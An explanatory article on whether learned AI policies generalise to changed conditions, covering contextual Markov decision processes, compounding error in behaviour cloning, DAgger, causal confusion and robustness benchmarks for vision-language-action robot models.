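# Can learned AI policies generalise to changed conditions, and can their competence be made explicit?

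## What is a learned policy, and what can change around it?

A learned policy is a rule for choosing actions that a machine acquires from examples or reward rather than from a programmer. Such policies steer robot arms, play video games and operate software. The rule is usually a neural network that takes in numbers describing the situation and outputs an action. Researchers ask how well a policy works when the scene, the rules or the physics differ from those in training, and whether people can turn what the network has learned into something that they, or other machines, can read, check and reuse.

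Suppose a robot arm has to put a cup on a shelf. The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next: the angles of the joints, the position of the cup, the height of the shelf, and whether the gripper holds anything. An action is one command to the motors, and a single attempt may need a few hundred of them. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one attempt, which ends when the cup is on the shelf or breaks on the floor. A trajectory produced by the policy itself is also called a rollout. A reward is a number that scores what happened, say 1 when the cup stands on the shelf and 0 otherwise. The dynamics determine how likely each next state is, given the current state and action. Together, the states, actions, rewards and dynamics form a Markov decision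 process, the field's standard model of acting over time. In practice, the policy usually gets only an observation with part of the state, such as a camera image, which does not show how heavy the cup is.

### Two ways to train a policy

In imitation learning, a person guides the arm through the task and a computer records each state together with the action the person chose. Fifty recordings of 200 steps give 10,000 pairs. Behaviour cloning, the plainest form of the method, treats these pairs as ordinary training data for prediction. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, gives the objective in this form:

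$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, f(s_j,\theta)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, $M$ for the number of pairs, $f(s_j,\theta)$ for the network's output in state $s_j$, and $\ell$ for the penalty when that output differs from the person's action $a_j$. For continuous motor commands, a common penalty is the squared distance between the two actions. For a choice among a few fixed actions, it is $-\ln \pi(a_j \mid s_j,\theta)$, which is large when the network gives the person's choice a low probability. The formula measures agreement with the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visited, not success at the task. When the network is in use, a small error can carry the arm into states that no recording contains, where it makes further errors. When the starting point is a pretrained language or vision-language model, the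 same procedure is called supervised fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning dispenses with the demonstrator. The arm makes its own attempts, and the training algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. The objective is the policy with the highest expected total reward, or return:

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t r_{t+1}\Big]$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ averages over starting states and over randomness in the policy and the world. The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away is worth about 0.37 of an immediate one, so placing the cup quickly is worth more than placing it slowly. The arm can learn to hold a cup without being shown how, and it may learn a grip that no person would have chosen. But someone has to define the reward, and a reward of 1 for "cup on shelf"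 does not penalise slamming the cup down.

Both formulas average only over the situations in training, so a kitchen that the training left out has no effect on either. Much of reinforcement learning research long ignored this problem because its popular benchmarks, such as Atari games, test a policy in the same environment it trained in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) describe in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* how the resulting policies perform badly on slightly adjusted versions of a task, and often fail when only the random seed for the starting position changes.

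### A family of environments

Researchers usually describe such differences precisely with a contextual Markov decision process. Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015) introduced it in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*, using the example of a website and its visitors. A visitor's age, location and device stay fixed during the visit and affect how the visitor behaves, but they have to be inferred from that behaviour. Such a fixed parameter is called the context, $c$.

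For the cup robot, the context is whatever stays put during one attempt and may differ in the next: the height of the shelf, the weight of the cup, the lighting, the instruction. Each value of $c$ picks out one ordinary Markov decision process, and the contextual process is the whole family. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025), in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts*, write $J(\pi, c)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ in context $c$. An experimenter chooses a set of training contexts $C_{\text{train}}$ and a set of test contexts $C_{\text{test}}$, lets the policy learn only on the first, and reports its average on the second:

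$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim C_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi, c)\big]$$

Procgen, a suite of arcade-style games from OpenAI, is an example of this scheme. A seed number generates each level, so the seed is the context. The standard protocol trains a policy on 200 fixed levels for 25 million steps, then tests it on levels from the game's full range.

Kirk and colleagues sort contexts by the part of the process that they alter, which gives four kinds of change.

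| What changes | Part of the process | Example with the cup |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state or layout | where an attempt begins | the cup lies on its side; a jar stands on the shelf |
| Appearance | how the state turns into an observation | evening light; a blue cup where training had white ones |
| Dynamics | how actions change the state | a full cup, heavier than the empty ones; a wet handle |
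| Goal | the reward | the upper shelf is now the right one |

The four kinds of change make different demands on a policy. A pure change of appearance should not change its behaviour. The arm should reach for the blue cup exactly as it reached for the white one, and a policy that fails has made its actions depend on something irrelevant. When the dynamics or the goal changes, the right action can differ even if the image is identical. A full cup with a lid looks like an empty one, and no image shows that the owner now prefers the upper shelf. A policy that has to serve several goals therefore generally needs some signal of which one applies, such as a written instruction. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) uses a thermostat to distinguish a change of goal from a change of dynamics. A controller that learned to hold 22°C has a new goal if it must now hold 18°C. If it is moved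 from a block of flats to an office and must still hold 22°C, it has the same goal, but the building's physics are different.

A single policy can work tolerably well across some changes of dynamics. For example, a firm grip works for both light and heavy cups. Other changes require different policies. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a borrowed laptop whose trackpad scrolls the wrong way. "Swipe up" and "swipe down" have no sensible average, and training across randomly varied settings can produce a compromise that works poorly for both scroll directions.

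Real situations combine several kinds of change. A self-driving car in a new city meets different streets, weather, road surfaces and destinations at once. Test environments cover the kinds unevenly. Of the 55 that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 vary the starting state or layout, 29 the appearance, 20 the goal and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies the dynamics alone, and none varies the goal alone. This is largely because repainting a simulated kitchen takes less work than building a simulator with adjustable physics. A claim that policies "generalise" may therefore rest on changes in appearance alone, so it helps to ask which of the four kinds the experimenter changed.

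### How far from training, and with how much practice

Suppose the training shelves were between 80 and 160 centimetres high. A test at 120 centimetres requires interpolation, since that height is within the training range, and a test at 190 requires extrapolation beyond that range. A test value can count as interpolation without being close to any training value. In one experiment, Jeen trained policies on simulated bodies with mass and damping at 0.5 and 1.5 times the usual values, then tested them at 1.0 (interpolation) and 2.0 (extrapolation).

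With two or more factors, there is a case between interpolation and extrapolation. If every heavy cup in training went on a low shelf and every light cup on a high one, putting a heavy cup on a high shelf combines two familiar values in an unfamiliar way. Kirk and colleagues call this combinatorial interpolation. In their example, training varies gravity while friction stays at 1, or friction while gravity stays at 1, and the test lowers both together. The policy has no training data on how the two interact.

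Factors without a natural order, such as object type, have no intermediate values. A wine glass, for example, does not lie between a mug and a bowl. Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to new values of such factors as the hardest test, and interpolation along an ordered scale as probably the easiest. They also see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning, trained from scratch, to extrapolate correctly to values it never encountered without some source of prior knowledge. Chapman and colleagues go further and call the problem impossible when there are few training contexts and no known structure links them to the rest. With a pretrained model, it is harder to tell which values are new, because the training contexts include everything in the pretraining data. An object missing from the robot's own recordings may appear in many of the photographs used for pretraining.

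Tests also differ in how much practice the policy gets under the new conditions. Zero-shot testing allows no further training there, while adaptation may let the policy practise first. For example, a robot arm might make twenty attempts in the new kitchen and update its network after each one. The neighbouring fields of transfer learning and meta-reinforcement learning typically allow several such attempts.

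A policy can still adjust its behaviour during a zero-shot test. If the arm lifts the cup, detects that it is sagging, and tightens its grip within the same attempt, the test is still zero-shot, provided that the policy learned to react this way during training. The system built by Benad and colleagues is a borderline case. One network estimates the context from the last few movements, and a second network uses the estimate to generate some of the policy's weights. Part of the policy changes during the attempt, but the result counts as zero-shot because no learning step occurs.

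A policy should work with zero practice, even though a real robot could often have some, because the first attempt may already be dangerous. Even a policy that will keep learning after delivery has to be reasonably good when it arrives.

### A small gap is not a high score

The generalisation gap is performance under training conditions minus performance under test conditions:

$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = J_{\text{train}}(\pi) - J_{\text{test}}(\pi)$$

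It can mislead as a measure of how well a policy carries over, though it seems like the natural one. Here are three invented policies for the cup robot, with the share of attempts that end with the cup on the shelf.

| Policy | Training kitchens | New kitchens | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| B | 35% | 30% | 5 points |
| Random movement | 1% | 1% | 0 points |

B has a much smaller gap than A, but A has the higher test score, so A is the better choice for someone who wants cups put on shelves in these new kitchens. Random movement has the smallest gap of all. The gap also shrinks if the test kitchens happen to be easier than the training ones, and it means little if success is scored differently in the two sets.

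Kirk and colleagues recommend the test score as the main measure, with the gap as a supplement, but they see a case for policy B where a reliable forecast matters more than a high average. An owner who knows only the training scores would expect 35% from B and be nearly right, but would expect 90% from A and be badly wrong. This advantage is smaller than the table suggests, because B's five-point gap comes from one set of test kitchens and a policy that starts at 35% has little room to fall. Similarly, only a policy that starts at 50% or above can lose 50 points, so a reported collapse is hard to interpret without both the training and test scores.

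### What it means for competence to be explicit

A policy that works in a new kitchen may still be opaque. Its competence is explicit to the extent that people or machines can do five things with it:

- read it, and follow how it gets from a situation to an action;
- execute it, and get the behaviour;
- check it against a requirement before use, for instance that the gripper never opens over the floor;
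- edit one part, such as the target shelf, with a predictable effect;
- reuse it in another agent, which may have a different body or a different network.

Having some of these properties doesn't guarantee the others. The trained network can control its arm, and a copy can control an identical arm, but nobody can follow its reasoning by looking at the weights. Retraining can alter it, usually with side effects elsewhere. A recipe card ("grip the cup, lift it clear of the shelf edge, move forward, lower") is easy to read, edit and pass on to any robot, but no motor can run it until something translates words like "grip" into commands. A computer can run a decision tree with 50,000 branches and check every branch, but the tree is too large for a person to understand. A ten-line script of joint angles for one arm has the first four properties but is useless to an arm with different joints.

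"Explicit" also has a narrower technical sense. Jeen contrasts methods that encode the dynamics implicitly, inside the policy or an estimate of future reward, with methods that model the dynamics explicitly in a separate predictor, called a world model. A world model can be reused for several goals, but if it is a neural network, it is no easier to read than the policy.

Making a policy readable also does not make it general. The instruction "Raise the gripper to 120 centimetres" is clear, but it fails when the shelf is 150 centimetres high. The advantage of readability is that a person can predict this failure from the instruction.

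The need to check policies is a reason to prefer ones that work without further practice. Verification and audits are expensive, as Kirk and colleagues note, and engineers would probably have to repeat them after every update. If a robot arm keeps learning in its owner's kitchen, its policy soon differs from the one that was checked.

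## Why do copied action sequences go wrong when the situation drifts?

A cloned policy's small errors tend to lead to further ones, a problem called compounding error. Suppose the person who taught the cup robot always approached the handle head-on, and the cloned policy turns the wrist two degrees too far. The network now has to extrapolate from the nearest recordings, so its next command is more likely to be wrong than the last. This can happen even when the cup, shelf and light are the same as in training, because the policy's own actions determine which states come next.

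### The quadratic bound

The standard analysis comes from Ross and Bagnell (2010), who showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the damage can grow with the square of the horizon $H$, the number of steps in the task. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let $C(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of a run. Write $\pi_E$ for the expert, meaning whoever or whatever gave the demonstrations, and $\epsilon$ for the cloned policy's average error rate per step in the states that the expert visits. Then

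$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + H^2\epsilon$$

Until its first error, the policy stays in the expert's states, so the chance of at least one error in $H$ steps is at most $H\epsilon$. After that error, $\epsilon$ no longer bounds the policy's error rate, because it applies only to the expert's states. In the worst case, the policy then incurs a loss of 1 at every remaining step, for a total of at most $H$. Multiplying this total by the chance of an error gives $H^2\epsilon$. The loss in any run cannot exceed $H$, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the excess loss as roughly $\min\{H, \epsilon H^2\}$.

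Take a policy with a 1% error rate and a task of 100 steps. The chance of a run without any error is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If the first error is unrecoverable, say because the cup breaks, then step $t$ is lost whenever an error has occurred by then. The expected number of lost steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^{t}\big) \approx 37$$

If the policy corrects each error at the next step, it loses only one step on average. The table shows the same calculation for other task lengths.

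| Steps in the task | Runs without an error | Steps lost if the first error is permanent | Steps lost if the next step corrects each error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 37% | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 13% | 114 | 2 |

Both kinds of policy have the same per-step accuracy and the same share of runs without errors. They differ only in the consequences of an error, which an accuracy score on recorded demonstrations does not measure.

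For 100 steps the bound is $100^2 \times 0.01 = 100$, the whole run, which is nearly three times the loss in this example. The bound cannot be improved in general, though, because in some problems the loss does grow quadratically. Kääriäinen (2006) gives an example in which a predictor generates a sequence, using each output as the input for the next. A predictor that errs 1% of the time when given correct inputs can make about 29 errors in 100 outputs when it relies on its own previous outputs.

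### DAgger: labels for the learner's own states

If the trouble is that demonstrations omit the states the policy gets itself into, one remedy is to collect labels there. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns from the recordings by ordinary behaviour cloning.
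2. That policy performs the task itself, mistakes included, while a computer records the states it reaches.
3. The expert labels each of those states with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and a new policy trains on the whole collection.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the designer keeps the policy that does best in validation.

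In the cup example, the second round would include the badly angled wrist and the command that straightens it. The guarantee then depends on how much harm a single error can do. Let $\epsilon$ now be the error rate in the policy's own states, and let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The excess cost is at most $uH\epsilon$. For the 1% policy over 100 steps, this limit is one step if errors are easy to undo ($u = 1$), but 100 steps if a single error ruins the run ($u = 100$). *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) cites a proof by Rajaraman and colleagues that, in the worst case, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even if it can query the expert.

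Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple linear controller learned from a human player to steer a kart around a floating track. Behaviour cloning did not improve with more laps of human driving, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. DAgger's controller almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned policy often got stuck against an obstacle. The expert always jumped well before reaching the obstacle, so the recordings contained no examples of getting free. DAgger learned to get free because its later rounds included those positions. Its best version was still far from finishing every stage, travelling 3,030 units per stage on average, where a full stage is about 4,200 to 4,300.

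The kart experiment used about 1,000 labels per round for 20 rounds. At five steering decisions per second, 20,000 labels are a little over an hour of a person's driving. The Mario experiment used 100,000, but the expert there was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so no person had to provide the labels. Behaviour cloning had the same amount of data in these comparisons. DAgger also needs an expert who remains available throughout training and can judge situations that the learner got into. It requires running policies that are still bad, which does no damage when a virtual kart falls off its track, but a physical arm might break a cup in each early round. An optional version lets the expert make some of the decisions in the early rounds, and this produced the best Mario score.

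### When a longer task need not cost more

For more than a decade, the quadratic bound was the usual explanation of why behaviour cloning is unreliable. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that much of the quadratic penalty comes from how researchers had analysed and trained the policies. The arithmetic of the 1% example still holds, but it treats the error rate as fixed. It leaves open how small the error becomes with a given number of demonstrations, and whether it must stay the same as tasks get longer.

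Their result concerns policies trained with the penalty $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, known as the logarithmic loss. Adding this penalty over one demonstration gives the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy would take that whole series of actions in the states shown. Minimising it therefore fits entire trajectories, whereas counting wrong actions treats each step separately. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same state, the shortfall in expected reward is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

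$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $R$ the largest possible total reward, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies the learner can choose from. The horizon $H$ does not appear. Suppose a policy earns a reward of 1 for putting a cup on the shelf, and the learner chooses from a million policies using 1,000 demonstrations. With 95% confidence, the learned policy's success rate is at most 14 percentage points below the expert's, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000. If every step can earn a reward, $R$ grows with $H$ and the penalty is linear in $H$, whereas in the older analysis it is quadratic.

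The proof compares whole runs. The policy and the expert are in the same states until they first disagree, so the chance that they disagree somewhere along the policy's run equals the chance that they disagree somewhere along the expert's. Demonstrations provide evidence about disagreement on the expert's runs, and that evidence applies equally to the policy's runs. With enough demonstrations, most runs contain no deviation, so what would have happened after one hardly matters.

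The result holds only if the candidate policies include the expert's and all steps share one set of parameters, as they do in most modern networks. If each step has its own policy, a longer task requires more learning and the horizon penalty returns. When rewards are given at each step, the penalty also returns for some experts who choose randomly between actions. If no candidate matches the expert exactly, the remaining mismatch can again be multiplied by the horizon, depending on how one measures it.

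Foster and colleagues found, as predicted, that longer tasks did not increase the normalised shortfall for a simulated walking figure or an Atari game. The shortfall did increase with length when the task was to close brackets in the right order, because longer strings required a more complex expert. In these experiments, the expert was a neural network with the same architecture as the learner, so the policies the learner could choose from included the expert's by design. This is not guaranteed when the expert is a person guiding a robot arm.

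Under these conditions, with shared parameters and no further assumptions, Foster and colleagues also proved that querying the expert cannot generally improve on behaviour cloning. The theorem does not cover DAgger's seemingly conflicting results on the race track, because the kart's linear controller almost certainly could not reproduce a human's steering. Queries can also help for a reason unrelated to task length. If the expert's first move is very hard to imitate but easy to correct afterwards, a learner with access to the expert can skip that move and learn the correction.

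### When small errors grow exponentially

Robot arms usually take continuous commands, so a motor command can be 0.731 or 0.732. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that continuous commands can make errors compound far faster than quadratically. This can happen even when the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, both when the system receives no commands and when the expert controls it. The expert in their proof is also deterministic and smooth, so similar states lead to similar commands.

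They then considered learners that produce what they call simple policies. Such a policy is smooth, uses only the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. Suppose $n$ demonstrations allow an average error of about $\epsilon_n$ in the expert's states. For any such learner, there is a problem in the family they constructed on which the excess cost in use is at least a constant times

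$$\min\{1.05^{H}\epsilon_n,\; \text{a ceiling}\}$$

The ceiling depends on how smooth the learned policy has to be. The factor $1.05^H$, where $H$ is the number of steps, is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result holds however the learner uses the recordings, so neither a better loss function nor knowledge of the reward removes it.

The proof uses two possible systems with different dynamics, each with its own expert. A correction that steadies the first system makes the second unstable, and vice versa. For example, a firm push that stops a stiff arm from wobbling might make a springy arm wobble more. The demonstrations are not enough to tell which system is the real one. Sending no commands would be safe in both, but it would not imitate either expert. A policy that imitates well destabilises one of the two, and in that system a tiny error grows by a constant factor at every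 step.

This conclusion does not apply to Foster and colleagues' analysis because they measure exact agreement with the expert. A policy that chooses among a few discrete actions can match the expert perfectly on most runs, but one that issues continuous commands is almost always slightly off. Simchowitz and colleagues give an example in which $n$ samples reduce the error to about $1/n$, yet the learned value differs from the true one essentially every time. Rounding the commands to a grid would allow exact matches, but the rounding error can then grow in the same way. The conclusion also assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. If it did, it could consider only policies that keep the real system stable, and the exponential growth would disappear.

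The walking figure that Foster and colleagues trained also had continuous actions, and its performance did not get worse over longer runs. This is compatible with the theorem, which proves only that bad systems exist. On a system built to be difficult, Simchowitz and colleagues found that plain behaviour cloning with a squared-error loss accumulated large errors, and that sending no commands eventually worked better than every learned policy they tried.

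Common robotics techniques reduced the problem in the same simulation. A diffusion policy, which generates commands by gradually refining random noise, did better than plain cloning. Action chunking, in which the policy outputs several commands before its next observation, improved the results further. While a chunk runs, the policy does not react to small deviations, so it cannot amplify them, and a stable system damps them by itself. Robotics researchers usually justify these methods by saying that demonstrators may solve a task in several ways and the policy must represent them all, but here the methods helped even though the expert used only one way.

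An unstable system does not damp errors in this way. In some unstable systems, errors grow exponentially under any method that relies on demonstrations alone, however complex the policy. Better demonstrations can still help. If the expert keeps the system stable and the recordings are spread widely enough over the surrounding states, ordinary behaviour cloning works and errors compound only to a limited extent. For the cup robot, that would mean recording approaches from many slightly wrong angles as well as the ideal one.

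### Copying the wrong cue

A policy can also fail because it responds to the wrong part of what it observes. Suppose the cup robot's gripper has a light that comes on when its fingers close. In the recordings, when the light is on, the demonstrator's command is nearly always to keep gripping. A network that learns to grip only when the light is on will match the demonstrator at almost every step, but it will never pick up a cup, because the light stays off until the fingers close. In this error, called causal confusion, the policy bases its action on something that accompanies the right action but is not a reason for it. More recordings of the same kind may not correct the error.

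*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a related failure with two simulated robot arms. The right arm had to pick up a red cube and pass it to the left. The policy was an Action Chunking Transformer (ACT), a network that predicts a chunk of future commands from a camera image and the joint positions. A script with access to the exact state of the scene produced the demonstrations. During training, six other cubes, irrelevant to the task, lay on the table, always in the same places and colours.

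The policy completed 89% of transfers with the six cubes present and 23% after the experimenters removed them. The arm still touched the red cube in 87% of attempts, down from 99%, but lifted it in only 54%, down from 96%. Each figure is an average over three training runs with 50 attempts each. Action chunking did not prevent the drop, which is unsurprising, since chunking limits the growth of errors but does not determine which parts of an image matter.

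Chen and colleagues attribute the result to false correlations between the extra cubes and the correct actions, but their own comparison suggests that this may be only part of the explanation. They trained other policies on scenes in which the extra cubes varied in position and colour. When these scenes almost always contained six cubes, the policies still succeeded on the bare table only 34% of the time, even though randomly placed cubes could hardly indicate where to move. When the number of cubes was equally likely to be anything from one to six, success rose to 91%. The policies trained mostly with six cubes may have done worse because an almost empty table was too unfamiliar.

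The proposed remedy, Causal-ACT, adapts a method that de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine introduced in 2019. During training, it switches off a random selection of image features at each step, so that the policy learns to act with many different subsets. It then tries various subsets in complete attempts at the task, scores them by reward, and estimates which features help. Success without the extra cubes rose to 82% in the results tables. The accompanying text gives 88%, but that is the tables' figure for touching the cube. A randomly chosen subset reached 48%, so the search contributed a good deal. Chen and colleagues needed no additional demonstrations, but they did need a reward and trial runs, which pure imitation doesn't require. Varying the number of cubes worked slightly better, but it requires anticipating which variation will matter.

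### Stopping instead of guessing

No designer can anticipate every variation, but all the theoretical guarantees above assume that the dynamics in use are the same as in training. If they differ, even the expert ends up in different states. A driver who learned on dry roads and then drives on ice will see the car slide at angles that never occurred before. Goel, Pei and Wang (2026) point out in *Learning When to Stop* that if none of the states the expert visits at test time appear in training, even infinitely many demonstrations cannot determine the right actions in those states. Two experts could act identically on every dry road and do opposite things on ice, and recordings of their dry-road driving would not show the difference.

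Their alternative is selective imitation, in which the policy may stop partway through a task. The learner receives ordinary demonstrations from the training environment and recordings from the test environment that show the same expert's states but not the actions. Dashcam videos from a new city are an example, since they show where good drivers went without recording how they moved the wheel. Let $\tau$ be the step at which the policy stops, with $\tau = H+1$ if it finishes. The learned policy must meet two requirements:

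- Completeness: in the training environment, it rarely stops, so that $\Pr(\tau \le H) \le \epsilon$.
- Soundness: in the test environment, its expected cost before stopping exceeds the expert's cost over the same stretch by at most $\epsilon$.

SeqRejectron, the algorithm of Goel and colleagues, looks for a policy between one that always stops immediately, which is perfectly sound but useless, and one that never stops, which is complete but may be dangerous. From all the candidate policies that fit the training demonstrations, it chooses one to act and a small group of others as validators. The acting policy continues as long as every validator would take the same action, and stops at the first disagreement. On ice, for example, two policies that behaved identically on dry roads might recommend different steering, and the car would pull over.

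Too many validators would stop the car constantly, and too few would miss dangerous situations. Recordings from the test environment help the designer choose the validators. If the experts act deterministically and the designer accepts missing a disagreement on at most 5% of these recordings on average, 20 validators are enough, regardless of the length of the task or the number of candidate policies. This follows by symmetry: if 21 policies are drawn at random from the same pool, the chance that one particular policy diverges before all the others is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%.

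With this protection, the number of demonstrations needed grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, whereas ordinary cloning under Foster and colleagues' conditions needs a number proportional to $1/\epsilon$. Reducing the permitted error from 10% to 1% therefore takes about 100 times as many demonstrations instead of 10 times. Someone must also have recorded the expert in the new environment beforehand, so the method offers no such guarantee where no expert has been recorded.

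The larger drawback is that the policy may not complete the task. Completeness limits stopping only in the training environment, so a policy could be both sound and complete and still stop at the first icy corner on every trip. The definition of soundness also does not cover what happens after the policy stops. That suits a car that can pull over safely, but a robot arm that stops while holding a full cup over the floor still needs a safe way to put it down.

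## How do demonstration-trained policies perform when the scene or route changes?

Many standard tests of imitation learning can hardly detect a failure to generalise, because each test episode starts almost exactly where a demonstration started. Gavenski and Rodrigues (2025) showed in *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* that copying an expert's recorded actions can be enough to score well on such tests. In MountainCar, a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They replayed the commands from one expert attempt in 100 new episodes, ignoring where the car was. The average score was −104.9, and anything above −110 counts as solving the task. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, they looked up the most similar recorded state at each step and copied the expert's action. This scored 3,530, compared with 3,536 for the expert.

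The Labyrinth environment generates small mazes and guarantees that no test maze appeared in training. The policy sees the whole maze from above and moves one tile at a time. After learning from 100 mazes of five by five tiles, six imitation methods solved between 4% and 75% of the training mazes but only 0% to 5% of the test mazes. Plain behaviour cloning solved 37% of the training mazes and 2% of the test mazes. The low training scores show that several of the networks had barely learned the demonstrations, so the test results understate what imitation can do. With a stronger image network and longer training, behaviour cloning solved every training maze and 53% of the test mazes, whereas a textbook search algorithm solves every maze.

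### Robot arms in altered scenes

In robotics, most of the evidence concerns vision-language-action models (VLAs), pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They are usually tested on LIBERO, a collection of simulated household tasks for a robot arm, such as putting a bowl on a stove. The best models succeed in over 95% of attempts, but *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects are shifted by amounts too small to see.

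Zhou and colleagues tested OpenVLA, an open model pretrained on more than 970,000 robot trajectories, and the newer π0 and π0.5. All three had scored above 90% on the original tasks. The tests changed the objects' colour, texture or size, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the surroundings, or the task itself. OpenVLA and π0 fell to 0% when the objects were repositioned and when the task changed. Neither succeeded once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place, while π0.5 kept some success up to about 0.4. New colours, paraphrases and backgrounds generally reduced success less, though the effect varied by model.

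*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, one of which had extra training on reward. On unaltered tasks, the models succeeded 77% to 98% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of change lowered the success rate.

| Change | Average loss | Least and most affected model |
|---|---|---|
| Camera position or angle | 62 | 19 and 91 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 60 | 45 and 88 |
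| Blur, fog and other image noise | 40 | 10 and 70 |
| Extra objects or a moved target | 30 | 15 and 61 |
| Lighting | 30 | 6 and 72 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 14 and 50 |
| Background textures | 23 | 3 and 65 |

A moved camera changes where everything appears in the image, so a network that has tied image locations to arm movements reaches for the wrong place. A second camera on the wrist helps because it moves with the gripper. Under camera changes, OpenVLA-OFT, a refined version of OpenVLA, succeeded 60% of the time with a wrist camera and 17% without one. An unfamiliar starting pose puts the arm in a position the demonstrations didn't cover from the first step, and errors then compound.

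Some of these changes were large, with the camera swinging 15 to 75 degrees around the scene or moving up to twice as far away. The full benchmark has 10,030 altered tasks, and Fei and colleagues left out those that all or most of their models solved, so its scores understate performance on a random sample of such changes. But most of the tests alter only one thing, and when Fei and colleagues combined two changes, performance fell by more than expected from their separate effects.

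In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) also disturbed the robot's sense of its own position and the commands sent to its motors. They ran 93,800 rollouts with seven policies and 22 kinds of disturbance, each at three strengths. The policies succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbance and 40% to 63% with it. Hiding 10% to 40% of the camera image did the most harm, cutting success to a third of its normal level on average. Success fell to 39% of normal with noise in the reported gripper position and to 48% when commands were carried out one to five steps late. Extra objects on the table did the least harm (78% of normal), and changes to the objects' weight and friction, up to halving or doubling them, also did comparatively little (70%). The effects varied widely between policies, with motion blur leaving one policy with 2% of its normal success and another with 69%.

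Some of the loss in LIBERO-MOR may come from something else that all the disturbed runs had in common, because in two tests the loss appeared in full at the mildest setting and did not grow. One policy kept about 68% of its normal success at every strength of motion blur, and five policies kept 60% to 73% whether the instruction contained one irrelevant clause or three.

### Is the collapse universal?

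How far success rates fall depends heavily on the benchmark. Versions of π0.5 succeed in 63% of attempts on LIBERO-MOR and about 86% on LIBERO-Plus. On the two hardest kinds of change in LIBERO-PRO, moved objects and altered tasks, *VLS* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports only 11% for one version of π0.5. Results also depend on how the pretrained model is fine-tuned. A different fine-tuned version in the same paper reached 24% across the two kinds of change. It succeeded on 23% of the altered tasks, compared with less than 1% for the first version.

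Newer systems have also done better on LIBERO-Plus. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports a 73.1% success rate for a model trained only on the original LIBERO tasks, about five points above OpenVLA-OFT. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026), which predicts how the scene will develop as well as which actions to take, reached 87.8%. With altered starting poses, it succeeded 96.2% of the time, compared with 6% for π0. *ΔWAM* describes its training data as "official demonstrations", which could mean the original LIBERO recordings or a more varied set that Fei and colleagues built. Even the more varied set contains no altered starting poses, so practice on those poses would not explain the 96.2% result.

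### Memorised movements or a misleading cue?

Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to rote memorisation of action sequences and scene layouts. In one task, the arm had to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on the air where it had stood, and when they put alphabet soup there instead, the arm picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was replaced with "xxx". The policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when told to do both in one instruction.

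Fei and colleagues similarly found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well with a blank instruction as with a real one on the group of tasks that differ in their target object. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero. For example, the arm picked up the soup when the instruction asked for butter.

When Fei and colleagues replaced every camera image with a black frame, success fell almost to zero, which would not happen if the policies merely replayed a stored sequence. When only the outside camera was blacked out, three models had success rates of 43%, 44% and 67%. Several models also ignored extra objects and coped with new backgrounds. Causal confusion, in which the policy recognises a familiar scene and heads for the place where the target stood in training, explains these results better than replay. The policy can make small corrections near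 that place, but it does not search for a target that has moved further away.

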